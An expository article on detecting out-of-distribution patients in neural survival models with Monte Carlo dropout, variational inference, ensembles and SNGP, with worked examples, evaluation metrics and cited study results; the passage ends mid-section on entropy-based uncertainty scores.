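# Flagging Unfamiliar Patients in Clinical Survival Models with Monte Carlo Dropout and Similar Sampling

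## Survival prediction and patients unlike the training data

Survival models estimate the time until an event happens to a patient, usually death or the return of a disease. Researchers fit them to the records of past patients, and many newer ones are neural networks that take in scans, gene expression or many clinical measurements. The output is typically a curve giving the chance that the patient is still free of the event after one year, two years and so on.

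A network of this kind produces a survival curve for any input in the right format. Suppose a hospital trains one on cancer patients over 60, and a doctor later enters the record of a 35-year-old. The network returns a smooth curve that falls gently from 100%, much like the curves for 70-year-olds, and nothing on the screen indicates that the training data contained nobody of this age. Loya, Poduval and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Cancer Survival Prediction*, built a similar test from breast cancer records by splitting the patients at their median age of 60. They criticized popular survival models for often giving confident predictions for patients who do not resemble the training sample, even when those predictions are wrong.

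A patient from a population that differs from the training population is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD). One proposed way to spot such patients is to run the network many times on the same record, with random parts of it switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout) or with its weights redrawn at random. The predictions then vary from run to run. If they vary more for the 35-year-old than for the 70-year-olds, their spread could serve as a warning. Published tests of this idea have produced conflicting results.

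### Survival functions, hazards and censoring

T is the time until the event, and x is what the hospital has recorded about the patient. The survival function S(t|x) is the probability that T is greater than t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard is the rate of the event at time t among patients who have not yet had it. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) shows that the hazard equals the slope of −log S(t|x). Adding up the hazard from time 0 to t therefore gives a cumulative hazard H(t|x) with S(t|x) = exp(−H(t|x)).

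Survival data differ from ordinary regression data because they are often censored, meaning that follow-up ends before the event and gives only a lower bound on T. Suppose a hospital follows ten patients. Two die in the first year, and two more stop attending at the end of that year, so the hospital knows only that they lived at least that long. The other six enter the second year, and one of them dies. The hazard is 2/10 in the first year and 1/6 in the second, so estimated two-year survival is 0.8 × 5/6, or about 67%. Dropping the two who left would give 5/8, or 62.5%, and counting them as two-year survivors would give 70%. The 67% estimate relies on the assumption that the two who left faced the same second-year risk as the six who stayed. If they stopped attending because they had become too ill to travel, 67% is too high.

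### Cox-type and discrete-time networks

Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2016), in *DeepSurv*, kept the form of the classical Cox model and replaced its linear part with a neural network. The network outputs one number per patient, the log-risk g(x), whose exponential multiplies a baseline hazard shared by everybody. Writing H₀(t) for the cumulative baseline hazard, the predicted curve is

S(t|x) = exp(−H₀(t) · exp(g(x))).

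If H₀ at five years is 0.2, a log-risk of 0 gives 82% survival, a log-risk of 1 gives 58%, and a log-risk of 2 gives 23%. Training compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk at that moment, and rewards the network for giving the patient who died a relatively high log-risk. Adding the same constant to every log-risk does not change these comparisons, so the baseline hazard has to be estimated in a separate step. Whatever log-risk the network outputs for the patient of 35, the predicted curve is the baseline curve of the over-60s raised to some power, so it cannot have an odd shape that would alert a doctor.

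Discrete-time models divide follow-up into intervals and let the effect of a characteristic change over time. Multi-task logistic regression (MTLR) computes a score sᵢ(x) for each of m time points t₁ to tₘ. It codes a patient's history as a string of zeros (alive) and ones (dead), and allows only strings in which no one comes back to life. With three time points these are 111, 011, 001 and 000. The total score of a string is the sum of the scores at the time points coded 1, so for a patient who dies between tₖ and tₖ₊₁ it is f(x, k) = sₖ₊₁(x) + … + sₘ(x), and

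P(event between tₖ and tₖ₊₁ | x) = exp f(x, k) / [exp f(x, 0) + … + exp f(x, m)].

The probability of surviving to a time point is the sum of the probabilities of all strings with a zero at that point. For example, scores of −2, −1 and 0 give survival probabilities of 98%, 83% and 41%. In the original MTLR, each score is a linear function of x. *Deep Neural Networks for Survival Analysis Based on a Multi-Task Framework* (Fotso, 2018) replaces the linear function with a neural network. DeepHit, another discrete-time network, directly outputs the probability of the event at each time. *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel, 2019) describes DeepHit's training loss as a likelihood plus a term that rewards ranking patients correctly. These models can produce survival curves of many shapes, but for any input the curve starts at 1 and never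 rises.

### Why a 50% prediction is not a lack of confidence

A survival probability already expresses uncertainty, but a second measure is useful because a prediction can be uncertain in two ways. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them with a coin and a word. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, even after watching many tosses. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. Uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge is called epistemic, and in prediction it is uncertainty about which model is right.

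Suppose that 1,000 patients in the training data closely resemble a new patient, and that 500 of them died within five years. The predicted five-year survival is 50%, and it is well supported, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If there were only four such patients and two had died, the prediction would still be 50%, but the standard error would be 25 points. Conversely, a network can predict 95% survival by extrapolating to a patient unlike anyone in its training data, and that prediction would mean very little. Another reason not to read 50% as doubt is that every patient's true survival curve eventually passes through 50%, at the median survival time.

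How much uncertainty comes from chance and how much from missing knowledge depends partly on what the hospital records. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding a feature can separate groups that previously overlapped. A tumour gene test might split the patients predicted at 50% into one group at 20% and another at 80%, showing that some of the apparent chance was missing information. With a fixed set of measurements, data from more patients reduces epistemic uncertainty if those patients are similar to the one being assessed. Another ten thousand people over 60 would do little to improve the prediction for the 35-year-old. Repeated random passes are meant to measure this epistemic uncertainty.

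### What can change between training and use

Chen describes the data as coming from three unknown distributions: P(X) for patient characteristics, P(T|X) for the event time given those characteristics, and P(C|X) for the censoring time given those characteristics. Any of the three can differ between the training data and new patients.

A change in P(X) is a covariate shift. The patients may be younger, have more advanced disease, or come from another hospital. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) also list revised admission protocols and corrupted measurements as causes. In imaging, the scanner alone can cause a shift. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted CT scans of head and neck cancer by settings such as slice thickness and X-ray tube current, which change how an image looks without changing the patient. Some statisticians use the term "covariate shift"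 only when P(T|X) stays the same. Ulmer and colleagues do not require this, and the stricter definition would be hard to apply to the patient of 35 anyway, since data on older patients cannot show whether the fitted relation holds at that age.

P(T|X) itself changes when, for example, a new drug lengthens the lives of patients whose records look the same as before. If the record does not mention the drug, no score computed from the record and the old network can detect the change. This limit applies to dropout and all similar methods, because the same inputs give sampled predictions with the same spread.

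Censoring changes when a hospital shortens its follow-up or when sicker patients start to drop out. Even if patients' survival prospects have not changed, models refitted to the new records can make inaccurate predictions, and the usual measures of accuracy can also be wrong.

### Measuring accuracy and detection

The concordance index, or C-index, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the share of comparable pairs whose order of events the model predicts correctly. A pair is comparable when the data show who had the event first. If patient A dies after one year, B leaves the study after two years and C dies after three, then A died before either B or C and is comparable with both. B and C are not comparable, because B may have died before or after C. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1. Where predicted survival curves can cross, *SurvUnc* (Liu, Tao and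 colleagues, 2025) uses a time-dependent version that compares the two patients' survival probabilities at the time of the earlier event.

The C-index measures only how well a model ranks patients. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a model could predict every event time to be twice its true value and still have a perfect C-index. In their survey of 92 survival papers, about 72% relied on measures that did not fit the stated aim, often without justifying or correcting for their assumptions about censoring.

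The integrated Brier score (IBS) measures the error in predicted survival probabilities. At a given time, each patient's error is the squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome, coded 1 for alive and 0 for dead. A prediction of 80% gives an error of 0.04 if the patient is alive and 0.64 if not. The IBS averages these errors over patients and then over time. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. At each time, the calculation leaves out patients already censored and gives the rest extra weight to compensate. The standard weights assume that censoring is unrelated to how long a patient would have lived. When Lillelund and colleagues violated that assumption in simulations, the estimated C-index and IBS became increasingly biased and could improve even as the model got worse.

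Neither measure tests whether an uncertainty score picks out unfamiliar patients. To test this, researchers mix OOD patients with held-out patients from the training population and compute a detection AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD patient has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, familiar patients tend to have the higher scores. At 0.3, they do in 70% of pairs, so a hospital that flagged high scores would mostly flag the wrong patients.

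A score of 0.3 can be inverted to 0.7 only if somebody knows beforehand that the ranking will be reversed, and the direction may change with the outcome being predicted. Zhao and colleagues tested GEN, a detector borrowed from image classification, on scans with a longer exposure time. GEN scored 0.42 when the survival model predicted death and 0.63 when the model predicted local recurrence.

The AUROC can also contradict a comparison of averages. For example, suppose four familiar patients have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and four OOD patients have scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.30. The OOD average is more than twice as high, but only because of the patient who scored 0.30. The OOD patient has the higher score in only 4 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25.

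### Detecting unfamiliar patients, detecting errors and withholding predictions

Liu and colleagues separately evaluate three uses of an uncertainty score that papers on survival models often conflate. Their method, SurvUnc, trains a second model to estimate where the first will rank patients wrongly. For out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, they use AUROC to measure how well the score identifies patients from outside the training distribution. For misprediction detection, they correlate each patient's score with that patient's integrated Brier score (IBS), a measure of prediction error. For selective prediction, they withhold the most uncertain cases and check whether accuracy improves on the rest.

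Success at one of these implies little about the others. A 70-year-old with a common tumour may die unexpectedly early, giving a large error on a familiar patient. The model may also happen to extrapolate well to the 35-year-old and predict correctly for an unfamiliar patient. In selective prediction, withholding patients also changes which pairs remain to be ranked. Removing patients of middling risk leaves pairs that are easier to order, and the C-index can rise for that reason alone.

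Zhao and colleagues compared how easily scanner shifts could be detected with how much they harmed survival predictions. They trained models for four outcomes under four scanner shifts. For each of the 16 combinations, they compared the loss of C-index on shifted scans with the AUROC of their own detector, which scores a patient by how far the predicted hazard lies above the training average. The linear correlation was 0.26 and the rank correlation 0.05. The losses varied widely. For overall survival, the C-index fell from 0.658 to 0.657 on scans with thicker slices, while for the distant spread of cancer it fell from 0.891 to 0.593 on scans with a longer exposure. These figures are noisy, since each test set held 100 patients and only about one patient in eight in the full collection had a recorded distant spread. Even so, they don't support the assumption that the shifts easiest to detect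 do the most damage.

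## How repeated random passes produce many predictions for one patient

A trained network normally returns the same survival curve every time it receives the same record. Something in the network has to change between runs for it to produce a spread of curves. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout makes this change with a random step that many networks already contain for another purpose.

### The Monte Carlo dropout procedure

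Dropout began as a protection against overfitting. At every training step, the software switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability p, the drop rate, and divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − p to keep the average signal unchanged. A network trained this way cannot lean too heavily on any one unit. After training, practitioners normally turn dropout off and get one curve per patient. MC dropout leaves it on:

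1. Train the survival network with dropout.
2. For a new patient, draw a random mask, which is a list of units to switch off.
3. Run the patient's record through the thinned network and store the survival curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh mask each time, until there are R curves.

The weights stay the same in every pass. The average of the R curves is the prediction, and their spread is used to compute an uncertainty score.

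In a Cox-type network, each pass gives a different log-risk. If the cumulative baseline hazard at five years is 0.2, three passes with log-risks of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 give survival probabilities of 85%, 80% and 76%. If the baseline hazard is estimated only once, all passes share it, so the sampled curves cannot cross and their spread does not include uncertainty about the baseline. In a discrete-time network such as MTLR, a new mask changes the scores at all time points, so the curves can cross.

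In a recent engineering application, *WTNN* (Rives, Lopez and Bousquet, 2025) models how long military vehicles stay in service between periods of downtime. Its network outputs the scale η and shape β of a Weibull distribution, whose survival function is exp(−(t/η)^β). Each dropout pass produces a new pair, and so a new survival curve. With a shape of 1.5, for example, a scale of 8 gives 61% survival at time 5 and a scale of 12 gives 76%. The mean and variance of the sampled curves at each time of interest then give a prediction with an uncertainty band. However, the network's C-index was only 0.44 on two of the three fleets, which is worse than random ranking. The network was tested on the latest missions of the same vehicles it was trained on, so the test data contained no unfamiliar vehicles.

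### The Bayesian argument for dropout

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that the disturbance caused by switching a network's units off at random reflects missing knowledge and is therefore not arbitrary.

Bayesian statistics describes knowledge about a network's weights ω as a probability distribution. The prior p(ω) holds before any data arrive, and the posterior p(ω | data) holds afterwards. Many settings of the weights may fit the over-60s equally well and still disagree about a 35-year-old. Drawing weights from the posterior would therefore give similar curves for the over-60s and different ones for the 35-year-old. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of realistic size, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(ω) and moves q as close to the posterior as possible. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler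 (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(data | ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)).

The first term is low when q favours weights that make the observed outcomes likely. The second keeps q near the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose as q the distribution that dropout generates by setting random columns of a learned weight matrix to zero. Estimating the first term with one random mask per training example gives the usual dropout training loss. The second term needs more approximation, because the KL divergence between a distribution concentrated on isolated points and a smooth prior is infinite. In their appendix, they replace each point with an extremely narrow Gaussian and assume a large number of hidden units. The KL term then reduces to a multiple of the squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay, plus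 a constant. On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and suitable weight decay has already carried out variational inference, and each random pass uses weights drawn from q. The underlying Bayesian model is a deep Gaussian process, a stack of probability distributions over functions.

For regression, their predictive variance is the variance of the passes plus a noise term 1/τ, where

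τ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ).

Here l is a length-scale set by the prior, λ is the strength of the weight decay and N is the number of training examples. Because 1/τ is the same for every patient, adding it to each patient's variance cannot help identify the unfamiliar ones.

Gal and Ghahramani tested extrapolation on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Hawaii, training on the earlier measurements and predicting beyond them. The spread of predictions grew with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units, whose output rises in a straight line for positive inputs, but stayed bounded with tanh units, which level off. Dropout also gave a higher predictive likelihood than two competing Bayesian methods on all ten regression datasets they tried, but those tests used random splits, in which test and training examples come from the same population.

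Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of the predictions need not shrink as data accumulate, whereas the spread of a true posterior would. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, called the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with only ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known. Switching each weight on or off gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, none of which was the true one. MC dropout therefore assigned zero probability to the true model, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. The Gaussian approximations they tried had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2. They also noted that MC dropout always produces a distribution with many peaks, even when the true posterior has one. The peaks lie at the fitted weights and at copies of them with some entries set to zero, regardless of what the data leave uncertain.

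For flagging patients, the position of the peaks is a more serious problem than the zero probability. Any finite collection of models will almost certainly miss the exact truth, but its members could still disagree on unfamiliar patients. The peaks are a problem because the user picks the drop rate, often for accuracy, and training does not adjust it to how well the data determine each weight. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation explains what dropout training optimises, but the best distribution in such a restricted family can still match the posterior poorly.

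### What the spread responds to

A single linear unit shows what drives the spread. Let the log-risk be g = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and apply dropout to the inputs. Input i then contributes wᵢxᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and otherwise nothing. The mean contribution is wᵢxᵢ and the mean square is wᵢ²xᵢ²/(1 − p). Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of wᵢ²xᵢ² · p/(1 − p). The inputs drop out independently, so the variances add:

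Var(g) = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

The layer formula in *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) gives the same result once the outputs are rescaled by 1/(1 − p). The spread grows with the drop rate, the weights and the inputs. The formula has no term for the number of similar patients in the training data, so that number can affect the spread only by changing the fitted weights.

Suppose the inputs are age, tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes, each measured in standard deviations from the training average. The weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the drop rate is 20%, so p/(1 − p) is 0.25. One patient is 70, the average age in the training data, with a tumour 2 standard deviations above average and a node count 1.5 above. The products wᵢxᵢ are 0, 1.0 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 1.36, so the standard deviation of the log-risk is √(0.25 × 1.36), or 0.58. The 35-year-old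 is 5 standard deviations below the average age but has an average tumour and node count. The only nonzero product is −0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.25. The familiar patient therefore has more than twice the spread of the unfamiliar one. If the weight on age had been 0.4, the 35-year-old's standard deviation would have been 1.0, correctly ranking the unfamiliar patient above the familiar one.

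In exact Bayesian linear regression, by contrast, the epistemic variance of a prediction depends on the number of training patients, N, but not on the fitted weights. It equals Σ xᵢ² / (1 + N/s²) when the inputs are uncorrelated, each weight has a standard normal prior and the outcome noise has variance s². For the same two patients, Σ xᵢ² is 6.25 at age 70 and 25 at age 35, so the younger patient has twice the standard deviation for any N and s. With 1,000 training patients and s = 1, the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.16.

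The dropout formula also omits the noise s. In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) trained one-layer linear networks on two datasets, one with noise ten times as large as the other, and estimated the variance from a million passes. The variance changed with the drop rate but not with the noise.

Deeper networks might do better. With a squared-error loss, the average loss under dropout equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the passes. Training therefore favors a low spread for the patients in the training data, but not for other patients. A linear unit cannot lower the spread for the training patients alone, because the same few weights set the spread for everybody. A network with several layers might keep the spread low near the training patients and let it rise further away.

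A network's ability to show higher variance for unfamiliar patients depends on its depth. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) analyses networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If dropout applies only to the hidden units, the variance of the predictions is a convex function of the input. The variance for a patient halfway between two well-represented groups therefore cannot exceed the average of the variances at those two groups, even if the training data contain nobody in between. If dropout also applies to the inputs, a similar bound holds at the point where every input is zero, which in standardised data is the average patient.

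The theorem does not cover networks with two hidden layers, but Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, still found an almost flat spread in them. They fitted a one-dimensional curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a sampled Bayesian network both gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout intervals had nearly constant width. In a two-dimensional test with 10,000 training points, the dropout network also made large errors inside an unsampled hole without showing more uncertainty there. These results conflict with Gal and Ghahramani's ReLU example, which used networks with four or five layers of 1,024 units rather than two layers of 32 or 124. Architecture and training settings evidently matter, and a hospital cannot assume that its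 network behaves like the favourable example.

### Redrawing the weights

Variational inference can also use a distribution that adapts to the data more freely than dropout's. In the common Gaussian version, training fits a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for every weight, and each pass draws a new value for each weight from its distribution. For a linear unit with inputs xᵢ, the variance of the log-risk is Σ σᵢ²xᵢ². Weights that the data determine well can end up with a small σᵢ, so the amount of relevant data does affect the spread.

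If no training patient took a particular drug, the yes/no input for that drug is always zero during training, so the outcomes carry no information about its weight. Gaussian variational inference leaves the weight at its prior. If that prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, taking the drug adds a variance of 1 to a new patient's log-risk. Dropout with weight decay shrinks the same weight to zero, so taking the drug adds no variance.

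Gaussian variational inference roughly doubles the number of parameters. The usual version also draws each weight independently, although the data often constrain a combination of weights more tightly than any single weight. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that this simplification is known to underestimate uncertainty.

The spike-and-slab version combines redrawing with switching. Each weight is on with a learned probability πᵢ, and when on it takes a value from a Gaussian. This suits feature selection, because training can switch off unhelpful inputs almost permanently. A linear unit then has variance

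Σ πᵢ [σᵢ² + (1 − πᵢ)μᵢ²] xᵢ².

With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and π = 0.8, π times the bracket is 0.048, of which 0.040 comes from switching. The switching part grows with the size of the weight, as it does in dropout. So a spike-and-slab model can behave like dropout unless the learned probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

### Deep ensembles and distance-aware networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Each network produces one curve, and the disagreement between the curves is the uncertainty score. The networks are all fitted to the same outcomes where there are data, but they may extrapolate differently. When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different starts, the uncertainty rose in the gap and beyond the data, closer to what the Gaussian process had shown. Most of the useful variation came from retraining,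 which the single dropout network was meant to avoid.

Studies of turbulent flow found related trade-offs. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that MC dropout avoids the need to train and store several networks, but that its samples tend to be correlated and each layer may need its own drop rate. In *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024), dropout was slightly less accurate than an ensemble of 40 networks.

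Ensemble members can also agree when no data support their agreement. In the drug example, the networks disagree because each keeps its own random starting weight for the unused input, but weight decay removes this disagreement. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise a similar problem with bootstrap sampling, which trains each model on a resampled version of the data and so has no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data. They add to each ensemble member a random network that training never changes, so members can continue to disagree where no data constrain their predictions.

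The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) needs only one pass. It replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, whose variance is small when a patient's internal representation is close to those of many training patients and grows with distance from them. The variance is useful only if the earlier layers preserve differences between patients. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch those differences. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input, this limit also helps to stop the layers from mapping different patients to the same point.

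Lillelund, Magris and Pedersen (2024) adapted SNGP to survival data in *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis*. Their version uses a plain multilayer network without the residual connections that help keep different inputs distinct, so a 35-year-old and a 70-year-old could still have similar representations at the last layer.

### How many passes are enough

The standard deviation across R passes is itself an estimate. If the sampled outputs are roughly normal, its relative standard error is about 1/√(2(R − 1)). This error is 24% for 10 passes, 10% for 50, 7% for 100 and 2% for 1,000. For an ensemble of five networks, it is 35%.

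Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots and considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Rives and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 in practice. The number needed depends on how close the patients' scores are. If two patients have true standard deviations of 0.050 and 0.055, the estimates will be in the wrong order about a quarter of the time with 50 passes each, and almost never with 1,000. This random error usually pulls a detection AUROC towards 0.5. More passes reduce the error but don't change the underlying spread, so in the linear example above, the 70-year-old would still have the larger spread after a million passes.

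### Comparisons on survival data

Lillelund, Magris and Pedersen first compared MC dropout with variational inference in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Bayesian Survival Models* (2023). They trained a Cox-type network in three ways: without sampling, with Gaussian variational inference, and with dropout at a 25% rate. The data covered 500 heart attack patients (WHAS500), 4,024 breast cancer patients (SEER) and 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients (SUPPORT). They averaged predictions over 100 draws.

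On WHAS500, the smallest dataset, the C-index rose from 0.774 without sampling to 0.801 with variational inference and 0.798 with dropout, but the test set had only about 150 patients. On SEER the three methods were almost equal, and on SUPPORT the C-index fell from 0.615 without sampling to 0.606 with variational inference and 0.604 with dropout. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because training continued until the C-index on the test patients stopped improving. On SUPPORT, variational inference also raised the integrated Brier score from 0.210 to 0.310, worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50% prediction, although the paper concludes that the Bayesian methods did not harm performance. Dropout's clearest advantage was speed, as training on SUPPORT took about a minute, compared with 40 minutes for variational inference.

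The 2024 paper added SNGP, three drop rates and two more datasets: METABRIC (about 1,900 breast cancer patients) and MIMIC-IV (38,520 intensive care patients). It also used a test called D-calibration to check the predicted survival curves. If the curves are right, a tenth of patients should die while their own predicted survival is between 100% and 90%, another tenth between 90% and 80%, and so on. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass. The table gives the C-index followed by this p-value.

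| Dataset | No sampling | Variational inference | MC dropout (50% rate) | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC | 0.604 / 0.853 | 0.634 / 0.059 | 0.632 / 0.760 | 0.631 / 0.964 |
| SEER | 0.703 / 1.000 | 0.699 / 0.678 | 0.692 / 0.841 | 0.698 / 1.000 |
| SUPPORT | 0.609 / 0.229 | 0.531 / <0.001 | 0.605 / <0.001 | 0.610 / 0.689 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.744 / 0.068 | 0.743 / <0.001 | 0.748 / 0.008 | 0.736 / 0.230 |

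Lillelund and colleagues present dropout and SNGP as attractive alternatives to variational inference. Both needed fewer parameters for a small network on MIMIC-IV, with 2,882 for dropout and 3,776 for SNGP, compared with 5,700 for variational inference. Dropout at the 50% rate also predicted survival times with less error than the network without sampling on all four datasets, when censored patients counted only if the prediction fell before their last follow-up. The calibration results are less encouraging. SNGP passed on all four datasets, but so did the network without sampling, and variational inference and dropout each failed on the two largest.

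A second test, coverage calibration, checks the intervals built from the sampled predictions against observed outcomes. Variational inference and dropout passed it on all four datasets. This is closer to a test of the spread, but it still uses familiar patients, and the researchers matched event times and censoring rates across the training and test sets. A method that gave every patient an interval of the same, well-chosen width could pass a coverage test with a detection AUROC of 0.5.

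The width of the spread also depends on the method. For one METABRIC patient, dropout and variational inference predicted similar median survival times, 122 and 128, but variational inference gave a visibly wider spread. These networks output a mean and a variance for each prediction and then draw from that Gaussian to represent aleatoric uncertainty, so some of the spread comes from this draw rather than from the weights. A patient's predictions can therefore be widely scattered because the network has learned that such patients' outcomes vary, even if the training data contain thousands of them.

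## Turning the sampled survival curves into one uncertainty score

Fifty passes through a model that predicts survival at 20 time points produce 1,000 probabilities for one patient. To rank patients by uncertainty, a hospital has to reduce these to one number per patient. Different scores can rank the same two patients in opposite orders. Most scores also depend on prognosis, so two patients whose sampled log-risks vary by the same amount can get different scores.

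### Standard deviations of survival and log-risk

Suppose five dropout passes through a Cox-type network produce log-risks between −0.4 and 0.4 for one patient. The cumulative baseline hazard is 0.10 at one year, 0.35 at three years and 0.70 at five.

| Pass | Log-risk | Survival at 1 year | At 3 years | At 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 94% | 79% | 63% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 92% | 75% | 56% |
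| 3 | 0 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 89% | 65% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 86% | 59% | 35% |
| Mean | 0 | 90% | 70% | 49% |
| Standard deviation | 0.283 | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.097 |

Write Sᵣ(t) for the curve from pass r and S̄(t) for the mean of the R curves. The standard deviation at time t is

u(t) = √( (1/R) Σᵣ [Sᵣ(t) − S̄(t)]² ).

One common score is the average of u(t) over the time points, which is 0.064 for this patient. Loya and colleagues used it with 50 passes in their breast cancer study. Liu and colleagues used 100 passes and took the maximum of u(t) over the time points, which is 0.097 for this patient. In their tests, the average and the mean Euclidean distance between sampled curves both performed worse than the maximum.

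The average depends on the time grid. Adding points at one and two months, when predicted survival is close to 1 in every pass, would lower this patient's score from 0.064 to 0.040 without changing any curve. Scores from two models with different grids are therefore not comparable. A score at one horizon, such as u(5 years), avoids this problem and measures uncertainty at a time a doctor might ask about.

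In a Cox-type network, the standard deviation of the log-risk (0.283 here) is even simpler because it involves neither a time point nor the baseline hazard. Discrete-time networks such as MTLR have no single log-risk, so they need another score.

### Spread in survival time

A score can also measure disagreement in years, for example about the median survival time, which is when a curve crosses 50%. If the hazard is constant between the listed times, passes 3, 4 and 5 give medians of 5.0, 4.2 and 3.7 years. The curves from passes 1 and 2 are still above 50% at five years. As *Using the spsurv R package for semi-parametric time-to-event analysis* (2026) notes, a curve that stays above 0.5 throughout follow-up has no visible median. Without those two passes, the standard deviation of the medians is 0.53 years. Extending their curves at the same hazard rate would give 1.15 years for all five,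 so leaving them out removes more than half of the spread.

The mean survival time has a similar problem, because it depends on the whole tail of the curve. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, point out that limited follow-up may make it impossible to identify the mean from the data, while quantiles remain identifiable over a useful range. One could replace the median with an earlier quantile, such as the time by which survival falls to 90%. Another option is the restricted mean, the average event-free time within a fixed period τ:

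RMST(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt.

If the points in the table are joined with straight lines, the restricted means for τ = 5 range from 3.3 to 4.1 years, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 months. Every pass has a restricted mean, but the score doesn't capture disagreement about survival after year five.

The sampled curves can differ widely in survival probability but little in survival time, or the reverse. *PIONEER* (2026), which describes a model for predicting the results of cancer trials, relates the spread in time, Δt, to the spread in probability, ΔS, through the slope of the curve: Δt ≈ ΔS / |S′(t)|. A wide range of probabilities corresponds to a narrow range of times where the curve is steep, but a small difference in probability can move the median by years where it is almost flat.

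### Separating chance from variation between passes

The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about whether a patient will be alive at time t into two parts:

S̄(1 − S̄) = (1/R) Σᵣ Sᵣ(1 − Sᵣ) + (1/R) Σᵣ (Sᵣ − S̄)².

The left side is the total variance of an outcome coded 1 for alive and 0 for dead. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average variance that would remain if one of the sampled curves were correct. The last term is the epistemic part, which equals u(t) squared. For the example patient at five years, the split is 0.250 = 0.241 + 0.009, so variation between passes accounts for about 4% of the total. The earlier 50% prediction based on 1,000 similar patients would have the same total variance.

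The same law applies to a network that outputs a mean and a variance in each pass. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) uses the average of the predicted variances as the aleatoric part and the variance of the predicted means as the epistemic part. In the networks of Lillelund and colleagues, the final Gaussian draw mixes the two. If the means had a standard deviation of 0.3 and each Gaussian had a standard deviation of 0.4, the draws would have a standard deviation of 0.5. Storing the means before the draw keeps the epistemic part separate.

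The Alzheimer's paper interprets high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the training data contained few similar patients. With dropout, high uncertainty may instead reflect the drop rate. In the linear unit described earlier, raising the rate from 20% to 33% doubles the variance counted as epistemic. The formula correctly splits the variation in the samples, but it can't be used to determine what caused that variation.

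Huang and colleagues ask whether the gap between a patient's early and late survival quantiles could identify who needs closer monitoring. That gap comes from a single predicted distribution and mainly reflects chance variation in the outcome. It can be wide even for a patient who closely resembles those in the training data, if that patient's outcome is hard to predict.

Discrete-time models offer a split based on entropy. Let pₖ be the predicted probability that the event falls in interval k, with a last category for events after follow-up. The entropy of this distribution is H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. It is zero if one category is certain and largest if all are equally likely. Predictive entropy is H(p̄), the entropy of the average prediction, and it measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes leaves the mutual information:

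MI = H(p̄) − (1/R) Σᵣ H(pᵣ).

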